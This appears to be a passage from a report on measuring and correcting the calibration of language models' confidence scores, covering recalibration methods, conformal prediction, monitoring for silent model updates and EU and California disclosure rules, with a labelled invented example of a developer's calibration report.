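Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the graded answers by score, and wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and assigns them their combined accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy no longer falls anywhere.

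A lookup table is often enough to correct verbalized confidence, because models state so few different values. The company replaces each value with the accuracy of the graded answers at that value. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes the same idea, called histogram binning, for ranges of scores. The table also works for words, so the bookkeeping firm that found 188 of 200 "high" totals right can read "high" as 94%.

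Suppose the invoice company grades 250 totals and fits all four methods to them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Temperature (T = 1.35) | Platt (a = 0.65, b = 0.15) | Isotonic | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 39 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

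The lookup table ranks totals stated at 0.7 above those stated at 0.8. With so few answers, that reversal could easily be chance. Isotonic regression removes it by merging the two groups. Rare values are a bigger problem for the table. If the model had stated 0.85 three times and been right each time, the table would turn 0.85 into 100%. Adding ten imaginary answers with the overall accuracy of 74% lowers that to a more sensible 80%, or (3 + 7.4) / 13.

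None of the corrected scores reaches 0.9, so with a 90% threshold every total would go to the clerk.

More flexible methods need more labels. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 examples, because it then tends to overfit. The company has to test any method on graded answers that it didn't use for fitting. The lookup table, for example, has an ECE of exactly zero on the 250 totals used to fit it, but that doesn't show how well calibrated it will be on the next 250.

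Studies differ on which method works best. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, found Platt scaling consistently better than the other three. Zollo and colleagues found isotonic regression clearly best for token confidence, even though they fitted it on only 400 questions. The two teams used different scores and labels, so a deployer might as well try several methods and keep the one with the lowest Brier score on held-out answers.

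### Why rescaling can't improve the ranking

If the model gives two totals a confidence of 0.9 and only one is right, every method above gives both the same corrected score. Temperature and Platt scaling keep different scores in their original order (as long as a is positive), so they don't change AUROC, a point also made in one of scikit-learn's worked examples. For the 250 invoices, AUROC is 0.63 before and after. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.64 and the lookup table to 0.65, but only on the invoices used for fitting, where both methods benefit from chance differences.

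The one exception is that a temperature applied to several options can reorder answers to different questions. At T = 2, an answer at 0.58 with three alternatives at 0.14 each drops to 0.40, while an answer at 0.55 with a single alternative at 0.45 drops only to 0.53. The new order is not necessarily better than the old one. To separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably, the company needs more information about each answer.

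### Training an estimator with few labels

One source of such information is a model trained to predict whether an answer is right. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to do this on answers that a stronger model had graded. On MMLU questions without the answer options, about 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat simpler methods, including asking the model for its confidence and grouping ten sampled answers by meaning. A thousand examples were almost as useful as 20,000, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. The thousand apparently doesn't include the separate examples (2,000 in the main set-up) that the researchers used to fit a temperature.

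The estimator had to change the model's internal features, which Kapoor and colleagues did with LoRA. A small classifier on top of the unchanged model did much worse on open-ended questions. They also trained a version on incorrect answers substituted for the model's real ones, keeping the original grades. This version could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong, yet it did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than the full estimator. Such an estimator therefore partly learns which topics are risky, and a deployer's risky topics may be different.

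Mistral 7B predicted the mistakes of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself. So in principle, the invoice company could train an open model to estimate whether the totals extracted by a closed commercial model are correct, without access to that model's weights or token probabilities.

Later work further reduced the need for labels. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* first trains a model to predict how often its own sampled answers would agree, which requires no grading, and then adjusts the predictions with correctness labels. With 1,000 labels, this method performed about 98% as well as training on more than 560,000. It saves labels but not computing, since the researchers sampled twenty answers to each training question. The study covers only short factual questions and three open models from 2024.

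Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, uses no correctness labels. The model answers each of a few hundred questions twice, and a program records whether the two answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but over many questions with similar scores, the share of matches estimates how often the model repeats itself. Isotonic regression then maps each score to that share. Once fitted, the method needs only one answer per question.

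| Average over 36 pairs of model and question set | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token confidence | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token confidence corrected with matches | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| New score trained on matches, then corrected | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| New score trained and corrected with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

In the second row, rescaling cut ECE by about two thirds but did not improve the ranking, and AUROC fell slightly. Training a new score on the model's internal state did improve the ranking. Labels still helped, most of all on factual questions, where ECE was 0.094 for corrected token confidence and 0.064 with labels. BASC calibrates a score to agreement, so, like consistency scores, it can give high confidence to mistakes the model repeats. The company should use some of its grading to check for these mistakes.

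### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction uses graded examples to return a set of answers instead of one answer with a score. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the set then contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided the graded examples resemble the cases in use. For example, a company that sorts IT requests into eight categories could use 99 graded requests to decide which categories to include in the set for each new request.

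1. For each graded request, it calculates s = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right category.
2. It sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. With n examples and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new request, it returns every category for which 1 − probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, a category needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included. A request with 0.55 for "hardware", 0.25 for "access" and 0.12 for "network" gets the set "hardware or access". A request with 0.95 for one category gets only that category.

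The guarantee depends on the new request coming from the same source as the other 99. If it does, its value of s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in their joint ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee applies to all requests together, so a company that wants to automate the single-category cases can easily misread it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 requests get a single category and 84% of those are right, while 96% of the other 500 sets contain the right category. Overall coverage is 90%, but 16% of the automated decisions are wrong. The company would have to grade the single-category cases separately, just as the invoice company has to measure accuracy above its threshold.

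Invoice totals are even harder because there is no fixed list of options. The company could collect candidates by sampling, but if the right total is missing from the samples for more than 10% of invoices, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage.

### Conformal prediction in a new domain

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), adapted the method to cases that don't resemble the graded examples. Their version gives more weight to graded examples whose prompts are close in meaning to those in the new domain. The company needs a batch of prompts from the new domain, but doesn't have to grade them.

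An embedding model first turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell old prompts from new ones, and its odds supply the weights, as in the reweighting of the developer's invoices described earlier. Example i gets the share

wᵢ / (Σⱼ wⱼ + λ)

where λ is a safety margin equal to the largest weight. The threshold is the lowest value of s at which the shares add up to 90%. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

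Suppose 60 of the 99 graded requests are unlike the new ones and get a weight of 0.5, while the other 39 get a weight of 2. The weights add up to 108, and λ brings the total to 110, so the threshold has to cover 90% of that, a weight of 99. If the nine requests above the old threshold all have a weight of 2, the 90 below it add up to 90. The company has to include five more requests, which raises the threshold to the 95th smallest value, say 0.93. A category now needs a probability of only 0.07 to be included, and the request above gets three categories instead of two.

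Lin and colleagues tested this with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. The weighted version raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while making the prediction sets only modestly larger.

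It did not restore the full guarantee. The proof guarantees 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two domains, and nobody can measure that gap without grades from the new domain. The tests also covered only shifts between subjects within one format, a milder change than going from an exam to a company's documents. If the new domain is very different, a few examples get most of the weight, and once λ exceeds 10% of the total, every set contains every option, which the company would at least notice.

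### Borrowing a correction from another domain

A deployer without labels might prefer to use a correction that someone fitted elsewhere. Zollo and colleagues tested this by fitting BASC on one set of questions and applying it to another. They transferred it between groups of languages on the same mathematics benchmark, between two sets of mathematics problems, and among three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table shows average ECE.

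| What changed | Raw token confidence | Corrected token confidence | New score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Science and general knowledge | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The corrections transferred fairly well between languages. Between the two mathematics sets, the correction made the calibration of token confidence worse, so a shared subject was evidently not enough for it to transfer. A correction fitted and tested on the same set had reduced ECE to 0.045. The newly trained score transferred better, but on mathematics it hardly improved on the raw score.

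Yeh and colleagues tested how well confidence corrections work on data other than the data they were fitted to. Their system, RALC, applies Platt scaling to a confidence score and then has a language model rewrite the answer with hedges such as "probably" to match the corrected score. They tested five open models on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA. The table shows the average reduction in calibration error when the score came from agreement between sampled answers.

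| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction borrowed from another domain helped, and some helped more than the local one. Yeh and colleagues explain that a domain with only a slight bias provides little signal for fitting a correction, while a strongly biased domain produces a firmer one. Borrowing works only if both domains err in the same direction. Suppose a correction from an overconfident domain turns 0.9 into 0.8. If the deployer's answers at 0.9 are right 95% of the time, the gap grows from 5 points to 15. The results in the grid may also be better than a deployer would get, because three language models judged how confident each rewritten answer sounded, and all three benchmarks are public question sets on which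 these models tend to be overconfident.

*CALIBER* builds the correction into the model by training it on mathematics, and the benefit was smaller on tasks less like the training data. This training cut the 7B model's ECE by 87% on mathematics, 78% on graduate-level science, 70% on trivia and 59% on SimpleQA.

The same paper shows that two corrections can perform about equally well in the domain they were trained on and differ widely elsewhere. CALIBER asks for confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the confidence before reasoning to match the share of attempts that succeed, and the confidence after reasoning to match whether the particular answer is right. When the researchers swapped these two targets, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than the standard version's 0.028. On SimpleQA, the swapped version's ECE was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the standard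 version. A developer that tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to prefer the standard version, which transfers better.

A borrowed correction is therefore a starting point to test. With 100 graded answers of its own, a deployer can compare the Brier scores of the raw and corrected confidence, and check whether the raw confidence is too high or too low. A hundred answers are too few to fit a detailed correction, but they will usually reveal one that shifts confidence in the wrong direction.

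### When an upgrade removes the signal

Even a correction fitted on the deployer's own data applies only to the model, prompt and questions that produced it. *Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, 2025), a post by a staff member at the content-moderation company Variance, reports that the company had a working confidence signal that disappeared when it upgraded its model. In an online discussion, the author cited OpenAI's finding that post-training had harmed GPT-4's calibration and suspected something similar here, but called this "more of a hunch".

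This is one firm's account, and it doesn't establish the cause or show how often such losses happen. But it fits the evidence that post-training can push nearly all of a model's probability onto one answer. The failure it describes is also worse than a shift in scale, which a new lookup table would fix, so after an upgrade a company should check AUROC before refitting anything.

### Pinned versions and a fixed test set

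The easiest protection is to request a pinned version, a model name, often containing a date, that is supposed to always refer to the same model. A general name such as "latest" lets the provider switch models without the deployer changing anything. Pinning gives the deployer time to test a successor before switching, but only until the provider retires the old version.

Even when customers pin a model's name, they can't easily check that it still refers to the same model. Through hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, at an average rate of 0.86 per model service per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 services. The same model can also be more stable on one host than on another. Between June and December 2025, the researchers detected no change in a dated version of GPT-4o at OpenAI, but one in GPT-4o on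 Microsoft's Azure.

To see whether a change matters, the company can regularly run the model on a fixed set of, say, 300 invoices whose correct totals are known, so software can grade the answers. At the 4.5 cents per reading from the earlier example, a run costs $13.50, and weekly runs cost about $700 a year. Since the invoices never change, any shift in accuracy, mean confidence or AUROC beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the model or the software around it. The company can't use this test to detect that its suppliers have started sending worse scans, because the new scans aren't in the set.

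### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' own method is much cheaper and can run every hour. It sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation, so the method compares averages from two periods:

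S = (1/k) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods, and k is the number of tokens observed. To judge whether S is large, a program shuffles the replies between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. If the original S exceeds nearly all the recalculated values, the model has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test. Fine-tuning with LoRA was hard to detect with any method.

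The company can't tell from an alarm what changed or whether calibration got worse. A new graphics card in the provider's data centre might trigger one. The method also needs log probabilities. If the provider supplies them, the company can use the cheap check to decide when to run the fixed test set. Otherwise, it can run the test set on a schedule.

### When to measure again

Changes in the questions show up only in live data. If the system normally accepts 400 of 1,000 totals a day, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 30. A day with 470 acceptances suggests a change in the documents or the scores, and the company can see this without grading any answers.

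Random checks of accepted totals provide the most direct evidence. Suppose the company expects 6% of accepted totals to be wrong and checks 20 a day. It could decide in advance to raise an alarm if 20 or more of the 200 totals checked in a ten-day block are wrong. If the true error rate is still 6%, about 2% of blocks will trigger a false alarm, or roughly two in three years. If the rate has risen to 15%, the first full block has about a 98% chance of triggering the alarm. By the end of that block, though, the system will have accepted 4,000 totals, about 600 of them wrong. A company that can't tolerate this has to check more totals per day or lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

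| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, reasoning setting or prompt | Run the fixed test set before switching |
| Alarm from token-probability tracking | Run the fixed test set the same day |
| New language, document type or group of suppliers | Grade a random sample of the new kind |
| Unusual share of totals above the threshold | Look for a change in the documents, then grade a sample |
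| Too many errors in the random checks | Send all totals to the clerk until a new correction passes its test |
| Six months without any of these | Grade a fresh random sample anyway |

Replacing an expired correction can take less work than fitting the first one. If only the model or prompt has changed, the correct invoice totals are still the same, so the company can run the new configuration on invoices it has already graded and refit the correction within a day. A company whose model writes free-text replies has to grade the new replies from scratch. If the inputs have changed, old grades are of little use to either company, and each has to grade new outputs before it can refit the correction.

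## What developers and deployers would need to report

The invoice company has to run tests to learn many things that the developer may already know, such as whether a new version of the model states higher confidence than the old one. Developers could spare their customers some of this testing by publishing more, but the law currently gives them little reason to do so.

### What current rules require

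Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law on advanced models explicitly requires companies to report calibration. The closest requirement is in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan model, are high-risk, but those that only read invoices are not.

A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market must supply instructions for use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must also contain what deployers need to interpret the output. That last requirement arguably covers calibration, since a bank can't interpret a 90% repayment score without knowing how many borrowers with that score repay. A provider could reply that accuracy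 is enough, because the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare only accuracy levels and accuracy metrics. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage ways of measuring "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include calibration.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

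If the bank built its loan system on another company's model, it needs information from that company. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. If a firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Severe overconfidence that the original provider had measured would presumably count as a known limitation. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching these duties.

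The Act leaves open what the supplier has to share. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that suppliers share average performance, how much it varies between inputs, over time and across contexts, and the procedures used to measure it. That would come close to a calibration report. But these are suggestions for discussion, and the paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if they find the duties uncertain or excessive.

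Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists what developers must give firms that build on their models, including the intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, licence, and information about the training data, but it doesn't include any test results.

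Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). It includes a form that developers use to tell downstream firms which model a fine-tuned model is based on. This is useful because Du and colleagues found that the base model largely determined how much accuracy a product lost in Tamil. However, only regulators who request it receive the form's description of training, including post-training.

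In the same chapter, developers that sign the code promise to give downstream firms, on request, further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. If the invoice company builds its own system on the model, it could ask for any comparison the developer has made between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on documents. The chapter doesn't require the developer to run new tests.

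The code's chapter on severe risks uses the word "calibrated" in a different sense. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls a model evaluation suitably calibrated if its results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The chapter's examples of good practice include large samples, blinded graders, repeated runs with different prompts, and keeping test data out of training. A developer that already follows these practices when testing for biological or cyber risks would need few new methods to measure its model's calibration.

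California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the contents: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these items requires a figure for accuracy or calibration.

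The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to deployment and documenting how far the results generalise, but it lets each organisation choose its measures. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise planned changes to AI software in advance, and a manufacturer could use this to plan for recalibration. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, explicitly includes calibration, but it is meant for researchers and journals, and developers do not have to follow it to sell software.

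### Kim and Kang's checklist

Kim and Kang offer a more specific list for studies that compare stated confidence with token confidence.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt behind the answer | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | That the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer |
| Text before the answer | The full prompt and chat template used to read token confidence, and where the answer starts |
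| Combining tokens | The formula, such as a geometric mean |
| Grading | The rule for a right answer and the answer format |
| Measures | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE |
| ECE formula | The estimator and its bins |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the difference between the two scores, naming a better score only where the intervals exclude zero |
| Supplied answers | The source and exact text of any answer the model rates but did not write |

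Publishing the full prompt means including any text the chat template adds to what the researcher typed. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the template for the Qwen2.5 models added a system prompt that identified the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. The template for Ministral 3 added a long system prompt with an unfilled placeholder for the date. Another team could copy the typed prompt exactly and still give the model different text.

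Processing requests in groups can change a model's token scores. This happened with Qwen3.5-9B when Kim and Kang padded inputs to equal length to process them together, so they scored that model's answers one at a time. They also needed a backup rule to find the stated confidence in 331 of 19,604 answers, partly because one model often put the number in bold. They reported that leaving those answers out hardly changed their main result, which readers could not otherwise have known.

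The checklist is a good basis for describing one measurement. A deployer also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, how results differ between topics, and when the model will change.

### What the developer would supply

The form below adds these items. The last column gives the problem each one would help a deployer avoid.

| Item | What the developer reports | Problem without it |
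|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, and filters that can redirect requests | The figure may describe a configuration customers can't buy |
| Prompts | Full text, including anything the software adds | Nobody can repeat the measurement |
| Confidence score | Its type, how the developer read it, and how many answers had none | A deployer may compare stated confidence with token confidence |
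| Results for each question | Topic, confidence, and right or wrong | Opposite errors cancel in the average |
| Training stage | The same measurement before and after post-training | A good figure may belong to a model few people use |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Results with several system prompts, including roles and instructions on tone | A harmless-looking line may raise confidence |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions, repeated runs and intervals | Chance may look like a real difference |
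| Changes | Notice of new versions, and their results on the same questions | A threshold may outlive the model it fits |

Most deployers would not need the comparison of calibration before and after post-training, provided the developer states which stage its figure describes. The comparison would mainly help fine-tuners choosing between the two versions of an open model. The results for each question would help almost everyone, because a deployer can weight them to match its own mix of questions.

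They are also a partial answer to the complaint that a general model has too many uses to test. The developer could test ten broad topics and let each customer combine the results for those that apply, without having to predict what every customer does. With 680 questions per topic, an accuracy near 80% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Running all 6,800 questions with three system prompts would take 20,400 answers, or about $920 at the 4.5 cents per answer in the earlier GPT-6 Astra example. That is a trivial sum for a large developer, but writing and labelling good questions would cost far more, and customers with unusual tasks would still find no matching topic.

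Publishing the questions could spoil them for later use, because they may end up in the next model's training data. The developer could instead publish only the topic, the model's confidence and the grade for each question. Deployers could still recombine the results, but they couldn't test their own prompts on the questions.

One compromise is to publish half the questions and keep the other half secret. If the model later does much better on the published half, it has probably learned from those questions. Margins of error for each half would be about 1.4 times as wide as for the full set. Developers can also mark published test files with a unique string of characters so that others can filter the files out of their training data, but this works only if those others choose to filter. An outside evaluator could instead run a deployer's prompt on the secret questions and return only the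 scores. For 2,000 questions, the model's answers would cost about $90, and the evaluator would also need time to run the test.

Developers may object more strongly to releasing token probabilities, because a rival can train a model to imitate theirs more effectively using the probabilities of many possible words than using the chosen word alone. But a calibration report requires only one number per test answer, and a few thousand of these would be of little use for copying a model.

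Live access is a harder case, because customers need a score for every new answer. The provider could return one score for each extracted field and leave out the alternatives, which would reveal less but rule out methods such as Merdjanovska and colleagues' weighted confidence. Rounding the scores would also reveal less, but it could make it impossible to apply a threshold very close to 1, like the one Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

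Requiring notice of changes raises fewer objections. Schnurr points out that customers may not know to ask about a product update, so the supplier should tell them without being asked. To do this, the supplier needs working contact details for every customer, including those who use the model through a hosting company. A public changelog is easier to provide, but a small firm may not read it.

In the EU, much of this could happen without a new law. The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, is allowed to publish voluntary terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and it could attach a form like this one. If its supplier agreed, the invoice company could copy those terms even though its system isn't high-risk.

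### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the model. A developer tests Example-3 on 2,000 documents and fills in the form as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-3, version of 2 November 2026, low reasoning effort, no redirecting filters |
| Prompts | Full text attached; the software adds nothing |
| Confidence score | Stated after the answer; none missing |
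| Questions and grading | English documents, unpublished; right if amount and currency match |
| Overall result | ECE 0.015, AUROC 0.71 |
| Training stage | After post-training; ECE of token confidence was 0.02 before and 0.09 after |
| Sensitivity to prompts | An expert role raises mean confidence by 4 points and leaves accuracy unchanged |
| Uncertainty | Mean confidence minus accuracy is −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +0.9 |
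| Changes | 60 days' notice, with the new version's results on the same documents |

The developer also releases a file with one row per document. For brevity, the model in this example outputs only two confidence values, and the table shows totals instead of individual rows.

| Topic | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed invoices | 0.95 | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Printed invoices | 0.70 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
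| Photographed invoices | 0.95 | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Photographed invoices | 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Contracts | 0.95 | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Contracts | 0.70 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 looks excellent. Across all topics, 94% of the answers given with 0.95 confidence are right, so a company that saw only the summary would have little reason to worry about its confidence threshold of 0.9.

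Suppose the invoice company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 3,000 are printed and 7,000 are photographs. If the developer's results for each topic hold, the model will give a confidence of 0.95 to the totals it reads from 2,400 printed invoices and 3,500 photographs. About 72 of those printed totals and 525 of the photographed ones will be wrong. The company would therefore accept 597 wrong totals, about twice the 295 that a confidence of 0.95 implies.

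The company can also compare policies before it grades any invoices. Suppose again that a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $20.

| Policy | Totals checked | Wrong totals accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything at 0.95 | 4,100 | 597 | $20,140 |
| Accept only printed invoices at 0.95 | 7,600 | 72 | $16,640 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

Accepting every total at 0.95 costs slightly more than checking all the photographs, so checking them all is the better policy. If the company had taken the stated confidence at face value, it would have expected to pay only $14,100. The developer's sample supports checking them all fairly well, because the 95% interval for accuracy on photographs at 0.95 runs from about 81% to 89%, below the 90% at which acceptance breaks even. The company could not have worked this out from the single ECE, because many other combinations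 of topics and errors would give the same value.

With access to the test documents, the company could also find out why its results differ from the developer's. On the developer's photographs, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 points. Suppose the gap grows to 9 points when the company runs the same photographs with its own system prompt, and to 12 points on 200 of its own photographs. If nothing else in the configuration changed, the prompt explains 4 of the 7 extra points. The other 3 may come from worse photographs or chance, since a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points.

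A detailed form could give false reassurance. A manager might see two pages of figures and decide that the company doesn't need its own test, even though the developer has never seen photographs from the company's suppliers. The AI Act's preamble urges providers to give performance information that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. In this example, an ECE of 0.015 printed alone in large type would be accurate but would still mislead most customers with many photographs.

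The developer could reduce this risk by reporting the calibration error for the worst topic next to the average, listing the languages and document types it did not test, and giving the report an expiry date. It should also include AUROC, because a low ECE does not show that the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. These additions make the report longer and the product look worse, so a developer that is alone in adopting them may lose customers to one that publishes only the average. A common reporting form would remove some of that disadvantage.

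### What the deployer would send back

Developers can improve their tests only if they learn how models perform in deployment, but such results are scarce. Only nine of the 78 healthcare studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed described any monitoring after deployment. A deployer could report its results on a single page.

| Item | Invented entry from the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Task | Reading totals from suppliers' invoices, 70% of them photographs |
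| Configuration | Example-3, version of 2 November 2026; own system prompt of 400 words |
| Sampling | 400 photographs drawn at random in December from totals at 0.95 |
| Grading | Clerk typed the total without seeing the model's answer; a second clerk repeated 100 |
| Result | 328 of 400 right (82%), with a 95% interval from 78% to 85% |
| Contact | A named employee who can answer questions about the test |

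The developer could compare this 82% with the 85% in its own test. The difference is small enough to be chance, so one such report would be weak evidence. If 30 companies sent similar figures and 25 of them were below 85%, the developer should suspect that its test photographs are too clear. It should treat the reports as a warning, not as a representative sample, because companies with problems are more likely to write.

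The company need only send counts of answers by topic and confidence, not the invoices themselves, which contain its suppliers' names and account numbers. It can merge groups with fewer than ten answers so that nobody can trace a result to one supplier. The counts would show the developer that the model misreads photographs, but not why. To find out, the two could agree that the company will share a few invoices with the names and numbers replaced. An employee would have to spend time replacing them and might miss a detail.

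A company may also consider its system prompt or error rate a trade secret. Schnurr suggests that suppliers choose how to disclose information based on its sensitivity. They would publish general facts on a public website, share performance details with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The same scheme would work for information that customers give to suppliers. A third party could collect results from many deployers and publish only the totals, although someone would have to pay for it.

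EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after sale, and deployers may supply some of the data. The bank's results would then reach the provider of its loan system, but not necessarily the developer of the underlying model. The invoice company's most practical option is its contract, which could name an address for local results and require the developer to reply when they differ from the published ones.
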